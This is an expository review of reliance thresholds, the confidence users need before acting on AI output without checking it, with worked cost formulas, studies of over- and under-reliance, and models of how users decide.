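# Reliance thresholds: how willing users are to act on AI output, and what that does to the reliability of user and AI together

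## The decision to accept, check or ignore an AI's output

A reliance threshold is the level of confidence in an AI's output that a person needs before acting on it without checking. This threshold varies between people and helps determine which of an AI's errors they act on. The subject belongs partly to the psychology of advice and partly to human factors engineering, which studied how pilots and plant operators worked with automation decades before people consulted chatbots.

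*From Data to Wisdom* (2026) describes a health insurer whose AI system helps review medical reimbursement claims. The system can request further evidence, reconcile conflicting information and prepare a recommendation, but only an authorised reviewer may declare fraud or make a seriously adverse decision.

Suppose the system recommends paying a claim in full. The examiner can accept the recommendation and go on to the next claim. She can check whether it is right before acting on it, for example by opening the invoices and comparing the treatment with the policy. Or she can ignore it and decide alone, as she did before the insurer bought the system. If checking took no time or effort, she would always check, and thresholds wouldn't matter. But if each check takes ten minutes and there are sixty claims in the queue, checking them all would take ten hours.

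Suppose she has a colleague who has also used the system for a year, and both put the chance that this recommendation is right at 90%. She accepts any recommendation she thinks is at least 85% likely to be right, while he requires 95%. So she approves the claim and he opens the file, although they are equally confident in the AI. Suppose also that the 90% is accurate. (Agreement between stated or felt confidence and the actual rate of being right is called calibration.) Then over a hundred claims like this one, she approves about ten bad recommendations, while he spends nearly seventeen hours checking and gets a chance to catch those ten. The better threshold depends on how much a mistaken payment costs compared with ten minutes of an examiner's time, and a short formula expresses that comparison as a number.

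A single decision is not enough to infer a user's threshold. A newcomer might share the 85% threshold but give this recommendation only an 80% chance of being right, so she would open the file too. If she saw the system's true record, she would raise her estimate to 90% and start accepting. The colleague with the 95% threshold already knows the record, so seeing it again would not change his decision.

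### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

The examiner who approves the claim relies on the system more than her colleague does. She doesn't trust it more, although people would usually describe the difference that way.

The standard source for the distinction between trust and reliance is *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See. Earlier researchers had defined trust variously as a belief, an attitude, an intention and a behaviour. Lee and See separated these using a sequence from social psychology: beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose, and they treat reliance as a behaviour. Trust, they write, "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". Workload,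 perceived risk, the effort of engaging the automation and the operator's self-confidence also shape the intention to rely, and an operator who intends to use an automatic controller may still run out of time to switch it on.

A reliance threshold summarises most of what comes between a user's opinion of an AI and the decision to act on its output. The 90% is the examiner's opinion of the AI, and the 85% she compares it with reflects her workload, her sense of the risk and her dislike of opening files. This is a simplification, because a deadline that makes checking impossible changes her behaviour whatever her threshold, but it separates her opinion of the AI from her willingness to act on it.

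In practice, people can rely on an AI system without trusting it. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a judge who uses COMPAS, a system that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The judge may distrust it after a bad experience but still base a sentence on it, for lack of an alternative or to hand off some of the responsibility. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained of AI's hallucinations, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics but kept relying on it, partly because asking a human expert has social drawbacks that asking a machine does not. The student evidence comes from interviews and think-aloud sessions, so it is better evidence that people can rely on AI they distrust than of how often they do.

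People can follow an AI's advice even when they say they would be unlikely to. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students discussed five reasoning questions with a chatbot. For one group of 37, the chatbot argued for the wrong answer on each of the first four questions, and the students saw the correct answer after every conversation. On the fifth question it argued against their initial answer, and 61% of them ended up agreeing with it. The fifth question was one each student had felt very unsure about, but the researchers estimated that only about 40% would have switched by chance. Asked afterwards how likely they would be to follow the chatbot's advice in a real situation, the same group gave it 2.5 on a scale of 1 to 7.

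Users can also speak well of an AI's explanations without accepting more of its advice. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), hospital schedulers welcomed explanations of the AI's advice, spent more time looking at them, and in four cases linked them to greater trust and willingness to act. But they accepted no more of the advice than before, and their scores on a trust questionnaire did not rise significantly, which is a reason for caution about what people say in interviews.

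Whether users act on an AI's output is not a reliable measure of how much they trust it. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) studied analysts in a security operations centre, who kept the AI's recommendation in 74 tickets, 69% of the total. In two of the rejections, the analyst removed the recommendation because someone had already taken the action, not out of distrust. Chat logs often don't show whether users acted on the output at all. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that these logs record what a user writes next but reveal little about the user's beliefs and later decisions.

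### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Reliance can go wrong in two directions. Over-reliance is acting on AI output that is wrong. Under-reliance is rejecting AI output that is right.

Writing about automation in 1997, Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance "misuse" and neglect or underuse "disuse". They used "abuse" for designers and managers automating a job without due regard for what this does to the people left working in it. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Their example of disuse is paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits. Parasuraman and Riley also warned that large differences between individuals make it hard to predict who will use automation, which is the problem reliance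 thresholds are meant to capture.

Researchers still disagree about what counts as over-reliance on AI advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found three approaches. Suppose an AI recommends paying a fraudulent claim that an examiner had already decided to pay. Ten of the studies would count this as over-reliance, because the AI was wrong and she went along with it. Ten others would leave it out, because they look only at cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. The remaining two sort cases by whether the AI's influence did good or harm.

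*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets in which people judged skin lesions, suspected deepfakes, news headlines and other material with an AI's advice. The AI was right in 77% of cases. In 21% of all cases the AI was right and the person's own judgement was wrong, and people adopted the AI's answer in only 34% of these. In another 13% the AI was wrong and the person was right, and people kept their own answer in 80% of these. These figures imply that in every hundred decisions, people kept a wrong answer despite correct advice about 14 times and gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one fewer than 3 times, so by this count under-reliance is by far the bigger problem.

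But the AI was wrong in 23 of every 100 cases, and people initially disagreed with it in only 13 of those 23. In the other ten, the person and the AI made the same mistake. If nobody abandons an answer that the AI shares, as Berger and colleagues assume in their model, those ten errors also remained in the final answers. Counting them raises over-reliance to about 13 in 100, the same as under-reliance. Whether people hardly ever over-rely or do so as often as they under-rely therefore depends on whether the definition of over-reliance includes these shared errors.

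The narrower count is useful for measuring what the AI changed, but the broader one is more useful for studying which AI errors end up as decisions, so "over-reliance" has the broader meaning from here on. The examiner who pays the fraudulent claim has over-relied, even if she would have paid it without the AI.

### What the threshold applies to

"Confidence in an AI's output" could mean the AI's stated confidence, the user's confidence in the AI, or the user's confidence in the AI relative to her confidence in herself. A reliance threshold can be defined using any of these, and studies that call all three "confidence" are easy to misread.

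An organisation can have software accept every recommendation that the AI marks as at least 90% certain. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) simulates policies of this kind, which begin "Accept AI if confident, else ...". It treats the familiar arrangement in which a person reviews every recommendation as a special case, with thresholds so extreme that nothing is accepted automatically. These rules depend on the quality of the stated confidence. If the system displays 92% for every claim, any threshold accepts all of them or none. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses a mathematical model to show that a less accurate AI can leave its user better off than a more accurate one if its confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

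The user's belief is the examiner's own estimate of the chance that the AI is right. She may see 92% on the screen, remember an embarrassing error from last month, and put the chance at 75%. Many AI systems display no number, but she will still have some opinion. This opinion matters for behaviour. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), a study of AI that sometimes withholds its advice, users' confidence in the AI strongly predicted whether they accepted its recommendations.

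The user also compares her belief in the AI with her self-confidence, her estimate of the chance that her own answer is right. An examiner who thinks the AI is 80% likely to be right might defer to it on an unfamiliar kind of surgery but overrule it on physiotherapy bills, which she has handled for ten years. If *b* is her belief in the AI and *s* is her self-confidence, she accepts its answer when *b* − *s* exceeds some margin. People do accept the AI's answer less often when they are more confident in their own. In 206 trials where a participant's first answer differed from the AI's, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that people adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they were least sure of their own and 35.9% when they were most sure. The study had only 27 participants, and the researchers ran this analysis after the fact. The students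 in the experiment by Jones and colleagues fit the same pattern. When the always-wrong chatbot disagreed with them, 35% gave in on the fourth question, which they had answered with high confidence, and the 61% already mentioned gave in on the fifth, where they had felt unsure.

The evidence doesn't quite show that people compare *b* with *s*. On a question with two possible answers, a person with a fixed threshold on belief would also give in less often when sure of herself. A user and an AI who disagree on such a question cannot both be wrong, so once the user takes the disagreement into account, her belief in the AI is 100% minus her self-confidence. The AI is then likelier to be right than she is exactly when it is more than 50% likely to be right. The two rules can lead to different decisions when there are more than two possible answers, or when the user has not formed an answer of her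 own, as is usual for someone approving her fortieth claim of the day.

For that reason, "reliance threshold" on its own means a threshold on the user's belief. A threshold on stated confidence, or on the comparison with self-confidence, is always named in full.

### Telling right output from wrong

Two claims examiners can share a threshold and still let through very different numbers of errors. Suppose both accept an AI's recommendation when they are at least 85% sure it is right. The first is about 95% sure of sound recommendations, but her confidence drops to 40% when she notices a problem, such as a treatment date before the policy began, so she stops most of the bad claims. The second is about 88% sure of every recommendation, so he approves every claim. Raising his threshold to 90% would only make him check every claim, because he would still be equally sure of good and bad recommendations.

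The difference between them is discrimination, the ability to tell right AI output from wrong, whatever one's threshold. Berger and colleagues likewise separate it from a person's general tendency to accept or reject advice. In their pooled data, people adopted opposing advice 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong, so they could tell the difference, but not well. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) hints at why. Participants rated how sure they felt of each decision on a seven-point scale, and their ratings were only about 0.14 points higher with right advice than with wrong advice. The ratings differed by about 0.25 points between cases where the AI's certainty was high and cases where it was low. They therefore varied less with whether the advice was right than with how certain the AI was, though both differences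 are small and feeling sure of a decision isn't quite the same as believing the advice.

A reliance threshold is related to the criterion in signal detection theory, the mathematics of picking out a signal from noise. A criterion is the cut-off on the evidence at which a person switches from one response to the other. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the term to people looking for errors in AI-assisted work, and describes over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes and reflexive suspicion as one too strict. A criterion is set on a scale of evidence, such as how odd an invoice looks, while a reliance threshold is a probability, so their values can't be used interchangeably.

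The user's decision matters because wrong advice does nothing by itself. If an examiner catches a mistaken recommendation, the insurer loses ten minutes. Jones and colleagues argue that where the risk runs through human judgement, unreliable and misaligned AI systems both do harm only to the extent that people adopt their conclusions or act on their advice. This doesn't apply if the insurer lets the system pay claims directly, because no examiner reviews its decisions. The threshold that matters is then that of whoever gave the system permission.

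When a person makes the final decision, the AI's accuracy only partly determines joint reliability, the share of final decisions that are right when user and AI work together. Reliance thresholds also affect robustness, which is how well joint reliability holds up when the AI becomes less accurate or fails in a new way. Suppose a software update doubles the AI's error rate from 10% to 20%, but both of the original examiners still believe it is right 90% of the time. The examiner who accepts any recommendation she thinks is at least 85% likely to be right now approves twenty bad recommendations in every hundred. Her colleague still checks every file, so he approves only the bad recommendations that his checking misses.

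## Working out where the threshold should be

An examiner looking at an AI's recommendation can accept it, check it, or solve the case alone, and each option has an expected cost. Let *p* be the chance that the AI is right, *q* the chance that she would be right on her own, and *L* the loss from a wrong decision. Solving the case alone costs her *s* in time and effort (earlier, *s* stood for self-confidence). Checking the AI's output costs her *v* and corrects a share *e* of its errors. *L*, *s* and *v* can be in money or minutes, as long as all three use the same unit.

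If she accepts the output, she loses something only when the AI is wrong, so her expected loss is *L*(1 − *p*). If she solves the case alone, her expected loss includes the work and her own errors, for a total of *s* + *L*(1 − *q*). If she checks the output, it includes the check and the AI errors that the check misses, for a total of *v* + *L*(1 − *p*)(1 − *e*).

Accepting therefore costs no more than solving alone when

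*p* ≥ *q* − *s*/*L*.

She can accept output from an AI that is somewhat less accurate than she is, because accepting saves her the work. A check prevents an expected loss of *eL*(1 − *p*), and it is a waste of effort when that is less than *v*. So accepting costs no more than checking when

*p* ≥ 1 − *v*/(*eL*).

Accepting is the cheapest option only if *p* passes both tests, so the best reliance threshold is the higher of the two values.

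Take an examiner who is right 90% of the time on her own (*q* = 0.9). A wrong decision costs 100, solving a case alone costs 5, a check costs 2, and her checks catch 80% of the AI's errors. Her expected costs at three levels of *p* are:

| Chance that the AI is right | Accept | Check | Solve alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 80 | 18 | **15** |
| 0.90 | 10 | **4** | 15 |
| 0.99 | **1** | 2.2 | 15 |

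She should solve the case alone when *p* is below 0.35, check when it is between 0.35 and 0.975, and accept above that. Accepting becomes better than solving alone at 0.85, but checking is better still at that point. She would never check only if a check cost more than 12, and her threshold for accepting would then be 0.85.

The same pattern of two cut-offs appears in work on automated systems. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that gives each AI answer a quick score and can also call on an expensive check, such as a human inspection. The paper proves that if the score is calibrated, a policy with two cut-offs is optimal: reject answers with low scores, check those in the middle and accept those with high scores. The system discards a doubtful answer instead of solving the problem alone, and its expensive check never errs, but the reasoning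 carries over. Each of the three options has an expected loss that is a straight line in *p*, so the option with the lowest expected loss changes at most twice as *p* rises.

Their condition about calibration matters for the examiner too. If she feels 98% sure of recommendations that are right 90% of the time, she will accept some she should have checked, even if her threshold is set correctly.

### What moves the best threshold

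If a wrong decision costs 10 instead of 100 and nothing else changes, the acceptance threshold falls from 0.975 to 0.75. A recommendation that is 90% likely to be right is then worth checking on the expensive claim but not on the cheap one. So no single threshold suits all tasks. A person or organisation that applies the same one everywhere, such as accepting everything above 90%, will be careless with expensive decisions or waste time on cheap ones.

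The formula also settles the disagreement between the examiner with the 85% threshold and her colleague with the 95% one. If their ten-minute checks catch 80% of errors, her threshold is best when a mistaken payment costs as much as 83 minutes of an examiner's time, and his is best when it costs as much as 250 minutes. They both thought the recommendation was 90% likely to be right, and at that level checking is worthwhile only if a mistake costs more than 125 minutes, in which case he was right to open the file.

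This also implies that people who are bad at checking should check less. If the examiner's checks caught only 20% of errors, her best threshold on the expensive claims would fall from 0.975 to 0.9, because each check would catch fewer errors. She would then over-rely more often than a skilled checker, but this would still be her best policy, at least until someone taught her to check better.

Real checkers sometimes reject right outputs, which the analysis so far assumes never happens. Suppose that when the examiner checks a right recommendation, she replaces it with a wrong decision one time in twenty. Her best threshold on the expensive claims then falls from 0.975 to about 0.92, because when the AI is nearly always right, she catches few errors by checking and has many chances to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

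The formula also assumes that correcting an error takes no work beyond the check. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, assume instead that a worker who finds an error has to redo the whole task and may get it wrong. With the numbers above and *L* = 100, the upper cut-off barely moves, from 0.975 to 0.97, but the examiner should now solve the case alone up to 0.59 instead of 0.35. With *L* = 10, checking is never the best option, and she should switch directly from solving alone to accepting at 0.4. The 0.75 cut-off is therefore much less secure than the 0.975 one, and anyone setting a threshold for low-stakes work needs to know how much work it takes to correct an error.

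### Adopting an AI without judging single outputs

Sometimes nobody estimates *p* for each output. A firm may decide that staff will use an AI by default, or a user may have no idea which answers are doubtful. The choice is then whether to accept every output or none, and the relevant *p* is the AI's average accuracy on the user's own tasks. In the example with *L* = 100, that average would have to reach 0.85.

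Gans (2026) shows in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* that this average is easy to overestimate. In his model, tasks lie along a line, and the AI has the right answers at points scattered randomly along it. It interpolates between these points, so its expected error is small near one of them and large in the middle of a wide gap. The user can't see where the gaps are.

If there are *d* known points per unit of length, the average gap is 1/*d* long. But a task picked at random is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one, because long gaps take up more of the line, and the average gap around a task is 2/*d*. Gans compares this to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the span they are on, averaged over the distance walked, is 6.8 metres.

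The expected squared error within a gap is one sixth of its length, so over all tasks it comes to 1/(3*d*). A user who can't judge single outputs should adopt the AI only if

*t* ≥ 1/(3*d*),

where *t* is the squared error at which using the AI stops being better than doing without it. (Gans calls this tolerance *q*, which is unrelated to the *q* used here for the user's accuracy.) Someone who reasoned from the average gap would put the expected error at half its real value and adopt the AI in cases where it does more harm than good.

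A user who can see the error on each task does better, because she can use the AI near the known points and avoid it elsewhere. Exactly at the adoption threshold, using the AI for everything is worth nothing on average, while using it selectively is worth about a third as much as an AI that never erred, by Gans's formula. That is the most that judging individual outputs can add at that point, since his selective user sees the error perfectly. Gans measures error as a squared distance rather than a chance of being wrong, so his condition doesn't give a value for *p*. But it does explain why a good average score is a weak reason to accept every output.

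### Bias or a reasonable way to save effort

A user with the best possible threshold still over-relies. When *L* is 10, an examiner who follows the simple formula accepts recommendations that have up to a 25% chance of being wrong, and some of those recommendations will be wrong. Over-reliance alone is therefore not evidence of bad judgement. Researchers disagree about how much of the over-reliance they observe is reasonable in this way.

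Those who think users are biased cite experiments in which people kept accepting an AI's wrong answers even when it explained them. They argue that people who weighed the evidence should have become suspicious when an explanation was bad. Proposed causes include anchoring, in which the AI's answer pulls the user's judgement towards it, and a tendency to treat any explanation as a sign of competence.

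Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued instead that in many of those experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so people had little reason to check it. They tested this in five studies with 731 online participants, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had managed alone in pilot studies.

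One study varied the size of the maze. Without explanations, people accepted more wrong suggestions on mazes of 25 by 25 squares than on mazes of 10 by 10. Highlighting the AI's proposed path made no clear difference to over-reliance at either size, but it reduced it on mazes of 50 by 50, where tracing a route unaided was hard. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted path ran through a wall, so a user who followed it could find the mistake. In another study, written directions ("left, up, right"), which users had to trace for themselves, led to more over-reliance than highlighting and were no better than no explanation. In a small exploratory study, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 participants who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion.

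These results fit the formula, in which the best threshold rises when checking takes less effort. But a path that turns blue also makes errors easier to recognise, so the participants may have become better at telling correct output from incorrect output without changing their thresholds.

The bonus study avoids that problem, because money doesn't make a wrong path any easier to see. Its 114 participants earned $0.01 for each correct maze in one half of the session and $0.50 in the other, and they over-relied less when the bonus was higher. The estimated difference was 0.93 on the statistical model's scale (95% credible interval 0.41 to 1.46), which shows the direction clearly but isn't in percentage points. The formula gives an idea of how much checking was worthwhile on purely financial grounds. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, even a perfect check gains a fifth of the bonus on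 average. At the study's usual rate of $4 for 20 minutes, that is worth about half a second of work for the low bonus and 30 seconds for the high one. Anyone who checked a large maze for a cent had some other motive, and a few participants said they enjoyed the mazes.

In the last study, people gave up part of their pay to get explanations. They gave up about 17 more credits out of 100 on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for highlighted paths than for written directions.

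A later experiment on stakes, Johnson's *Raising the Stakes* (2025), found the opposite. Its 52 online participants diagnosed a made-up disease in images of block-shaped creatures, first alone and then with an AI that was right in 28 of 40 cases. Johnson told one group that the disease was mild and offered a bonus of £1.50. He told the other that it was life-threatening and offered £4.50, with a higher accuracy target. The high-stakes group took longer over their decisions with the AI, as expected on a cost-benefit account, but accepted more of its wrong diagnoses than the low-stakes group did. Accepting every AI diagnosis would have given them 70% accuracy, too low to earn any of the larger bonus under the stated rules.

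The formula can't easily explain this, since a larger *L* raises both values that *p* has to reach. Johnson suggests that the images made people unsure of their own judgement, so they deferred to the AI under pressure. In the low-stakes group, participants who took longer were more likely to keep a right answer against wrong advice, but that link disappeared under high stakes. The study was small, the effect was modest, and the bonus depended on the whole session rather than on each decision, but the study tested the prediction about stakes directly and the result went against it.

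The two experiments differ in how much a person could find out by trying harder. In a maze, anyone who traces the path can tell whether it works. Staring longer at an ambiguous image may reveal nothing, in which case *e* is close to zero and extra effort is wasted. Checking similarly failed to eliminate over-reliance in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people searching for information with a chatbot. There, 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but some checked the chatbot's answers by asking the same chatbot. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) makes the related point that sources supplied by the AI make its answer easier to verify, whereas an explanation may only make the answer feel complete.

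Other people's behaviour may also matter. In the simulations in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), making checks easier did not by itself prevent collective over-reliance, because the simulated users still tended to copy peers who did not check.

The maze studies are good evidence that over-reliance isn't inevitable and that people respond to how much effort checking takes, but the studies don't show that people respond by the right amount. To show that, an experimenter would have to estimate *p*, *v*, *e* and *L* for the same participants, work out their best thresholds and compare these with the thresholds the participants used.

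### Whose costs count

The best threshold also depends on who bears the loss. Suppose a mistaken payment costs the insurer 100, while the embarrassment and paperwork are only as bad for the examiner as losing 10. By the simple formula, the best threshold is 0.75 for her and 0.975 for the insurer. Even if she is perfectly calibrated and unbiased, she will accept every recommendation that falls between the two thresholds, though the insurer would want her to check them all.

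Huang and colleagues built their model around this gap. In their worked example, the AI is right 65% of the time and the worker 75%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the institution, which bears only 30% of the worker's effort. Under the rule *p* ≥ *q* − *s*/*L*, the worker gains from accepting the AI's output unchecked once the effort of doing the task herself exceeds 1.4. The institution would gain only if that effort exceeded 8.7, and in the example it never exceeds 5.

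A better AI can make this worse. If its accuracy rises to 70%, the worker's break-even cost drops from 1.4 to 0.7. Workers who are quick at the task but poor at checking then stop doing it themselves, which they did with 75% accuracy, and pass on AI output that is right 70% of the time. In the model they switch all at once, because a worker who gains by handing over one such task gains by handing over all of them.

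To show how real data could supply the model's numbers, Huang and colleagues used the records of one clinician reading 38 chest X-rays. The clinician matched the experts on every finding in 17 cases when working alone and in 15 when using the AI, while the AI alone matched them in 14. Using the AI cut the clinician's time per case by about a third. These results would fit a worker who saves effort while the institution gets less accurate readings, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance, and the researchers present the example as an illustration, not a test.

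Private incentives can also make people rely too little. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) considers a worker who gives an answer and then sees that the AI disagrees. The cost of solving alone is already spent, so *s* drops out of the formula, and she should switch to the AI's answer whenever her self-confidence is below the AI's accuracy. If an evaluator can see how often she switches and thinks less of her for it, she should switch only when her self-confidence is below the AI's accuracy minus a penalty, λ, which is how much accuracy the evaluator would give up for one unit less reliance on the AI. The penalty lowers the cut-off on her self-confidence, so the AI has to be more accurate before she accepts its answer.

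Almog tested this with 450 freelancers on Upwork, an online labour market. They sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, and after each first answer they saw the recommendation of an AI they knew was right 85% of the time. They earned $10 and could win a second job at double the pay, depending partly on ratings from a human resources specialist. The specialist saw every freelancer's final accuracy and, for two-thirds of them, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

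Workers switched to the AI's answer on 30.5% of images when their switching was private and on 26.2% when it was visible, and their final accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. Visibility did not make them choosier about which advice to take, since randomly cancelling 14% of the private group's switches reduced that group's gains from the AI by almost exactly as much as visibility did. Both groups relied on the AI too little, because always taking its answer would have scored 85%.

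Almog told the workers that the specialist would be looking for accuracy. He also told some of them that the specialist had heard about their strong record on the platform, and this made no difference. Their fear of being marked down for relying on the AI had some basis, however. When 93 of the workers whose switching had been visible later rated other workers, they took off 0.36 points for each percentage point of reliance on the AI and added about one point for each percentage point of accuracy. They did this even though their bonus depended only on correct answers, their own and those of a partner, who was more likely to be someone they had rated highly. A worker who expected the same penalty from the specialist and wanted the highest rating would switch to an AI with 85% accuracy only when she was less than 49% sure of her own answer.

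## Choosing a model of how a user decides

The thresholds people use can be far from the best ones. Almog's freelancers, for example, would have scored higher by accepting every answer the AI gave. Describing what people do requires a model of how they decide. Simple models need only a record of beliefs and choices, while richer ones explain more but need data that many workplaces don't collect, such as the answers people gave without the AI or the time they took to decide.

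### Hard and soft thresholds

The simplest model is a hard cutoff. A user always accepts the AI's output when *x*, her belief that it is right, is above her reliance threshold *τ*, and never when *x* is below *τ*. *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule of this kind by comparing expected values, much like the comparison of losses that gave the best threshold. In its experiment, 123 people watched videos of a robot, and changing their beliefs about the robot changed their scores on a trust questionnaire in most cases. The experiment did not test whether people decide by a cutoff.

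Fitting a hard cutoff takes little data, since one acceptance and one refusal at known beliefs put limits on *τ*. But a user who accepts one recommendation at a belief of 80% and checks another at 83% has broken the rule, and tired or distracted users will eventually do this. The hard cutoff is the right choice for software that applies a fixed rule, or for working out what a threshold would do in principle.

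For people, the usual repair is a soft threshold:

*P*(accept) = 1/(1 + exp(−*k*(*x* − *τ*))).

The new quantity *k* sets how sharply the user switches from refusing to accepting as *x* rises past *τ*. When *x* equals *τ*, the user accepts half the time, whatever *k* is. If *k* is 12 and two users both think a recommendation is 70% likely to be right, the user with a threshold of 0.6 accepts it 77% of the time, and the user with a threshold of 0.8 accepts it 23% of the time. If *k* were 100, the first user would nearly always accept it and the second almost never would, as with a hard cutoff.

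This formula gives implausible results near the top of the scale. With *k* = 12 and a threshold of 0.95, a user who is certain that the AI is right still accepts only 65% of the time. Replacing *x* and *τ* with their log-odds, ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)) and ln(*τ*/(1 − *τ*)), and estimating *k* again on that scale fixes this, because a user who is certain then always accepts. This version can be better for high-stakes decisions, where the best threshold is often as high as 0.95.

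A user can have a sharp threshold without being able to tell right recommendations from wrong ones. The examiner who was about 88% sure of every recommendation could have a perfectly sharp threshold and still let every bad claim through. A low *k* can also arise when each user is consistent but their thresholds differ. If half of a department have hard cutoffs at 0.6 and the other half at 0.8, the department accepts half of the recommendations its members consider 70% likely to be right, and its pooled records look like those of a single inconsistent user.

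To use the soft threshold, a researcher needs many choices from each user, with beliefs on both sides of the threshold. Ordinary logistic regression will then fit the curve. The researcher also has to measure the beliefs separately, because the formula uses only the difference between *x* and *τ*.

*Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* objects that earlier models often treat reliance as a cost-benefit analysis, although psychological theory suggests that emotions such as trust can drive it. The objection is fair to the expected-value rule but applies less to the soft threshold, whose curve only describes how often a user accepts at each level of belief and doesn't assume she calculates anything. The soft threshold is a good default for one-off recommendations that people either accept or don't, as long as it doesn't matter whether those who don't accept check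 the recommendation or decide alone.

### Trust minus self-confidence

A threshold on belief leaves out the user's self-confidence, which automation researchers included early on. Lee and Moray found in 1994 that operators' use of automatic control depended on their trust in it minus their self-confidence, on whether they were already using it, and on a personal bias towards one kind of control, according to the summary in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006). *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) describes a small body of research suggesting that, when people can turn automation on and off, the combination of trust and self-confidence affects their decision to use it, while its accuracy and the difficulty of the task do not.

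The simplest model of this replaces *x* − *τ* in the soft threshold with trust minus self-confidence, less some margin. Gao and Lee add inertia. At each step of their model, trust moves a fraction *r* (their *s*) of the way towards the operator's current belief about how well the automation works. Self-confidence moves in the same way towards her belief about her own performance. An operator using the automation switches to manual control when trust minus self-confidence falls below −*θ*, and switches back only when it rises above +*θ*.

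Suppose an operator's trust is 0.8 and her self-confidence is 0.6, with *r* = 0.5 and *θ* = 0.27. This example omits the full model's random noise. A fault lowers her belief in the automation to 0.2. Over the next three steps her trust falls to 0.5, 0.35 and 0.275, so trust minus self-confidence goes from 0.2 to −0.1, −0.25 and −0.325. She takes over at the third step, when the difference falls below −0.27. Engineers then repair the fault and her belief returns to 0.8. The difference climbs back towards 0.2 but stays below the 0.27 needed to switch back, so she remains in manual control even though she again trusts the automation more than herself. A model based only on current beliefs cannot reproduce this, because a colleague with exactly the same beliefs who never saw the fault would still be using the automation.

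Gao and Lee compared the model with data from 24 people who ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant in four-minute trials. Faults of growing size disrupted either the automatic or the manual control. Across four conditions, the model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in operators' reliance. Gao and Lee chose some parameter values to fit these same data, so the results show that the model can describe these operators' reliance, but not how well it would predict the reliance of new operators.

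Of the two sources of inertia, these data strongly support a gap between the switching points but only weakly support trust that lags behind belief. In the condition with the 79% fit, removing the gap (*θ* = 0) lowered the fit to 6%, because the simulated operators then kept swapping between the two kinds of control within a trial, while the real operators mostly stayed with one. Letting trust follow belief immediately (*r* = 1) lowered the fit only to 77%.

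The model suits systems that people leave running and sometimes take over from, such as an autopilot. It requires a record over time of who was in control and how well each kind of control was working, preferably with repeated ratings of trust and self-confidence. Most of this is unnecessary when a user is judging sixty unrelated claims, although slower changes in trust over many trials can still matter.

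### When nobody recorded the user's own answer

Many AI systems show their answer together with the problem, so the user never gives her own answer first. If her answer then matches the AI's, she may have taken its advice or reached the same answer on her own. In *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022) estimate how often people switch to the AI's answer in this situation, without observing the switches directly.

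Their method needs some problems that people solve without the AI. From these, it estimates each person's ability and each problem's difficulty, which together give the chance *c* that this person would have solved this problem alone. Let *α* be the chance that she switches to the AI's answer when her own is different. When the AI is right, the chance that she gives its answer is

*c* + (1 − *c*)*α*.

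Suppose two users each agree with the AI on 80% of the problems it gets right. The first would have solved 60% of those problems alone, so she switched to the AI's answer on half of the remaining 40%. The second would have solved 75% alone, so she switched on a fifth of the remaining 25%. The first user is far more willing to take the AI's answer, even though their agreement rates are the same.

Tejeda and colleagues had 60 people sort noisy images into 16 categories, with AI help on 192 images and without it on 64. Their model let *α* vary with the person's self-confidence, the AI's stated confidence and the AI's accuracy. People switched more when they were unsure, when the AI was confident and when the AI was more accurate. Another 75 people answered before seeing the AI's answer, so their switching could be observed directly. It followed the same pattern, though not at exactly the same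 rates, which is good support for the method.

The estimates depend on the assumption that a person's wrong answers are spread evenly over the other 15 categories. Under that assumption, someone who is right 60% of the time would make the same mistake as the AI by coincidence less than 3% of the time. If a blurred cat looks like a dog to both the person and the AI, they will share mistakes more often, and the model will count some of those shared mistakes as switching. Shared errors can be common. In Berger and colleagues' pooled data, the AI made 23 errors per hundred cases, and people had already made ten of the same errors, although many such tasks offer fewer than 16 answers, so more errors would match by chance.

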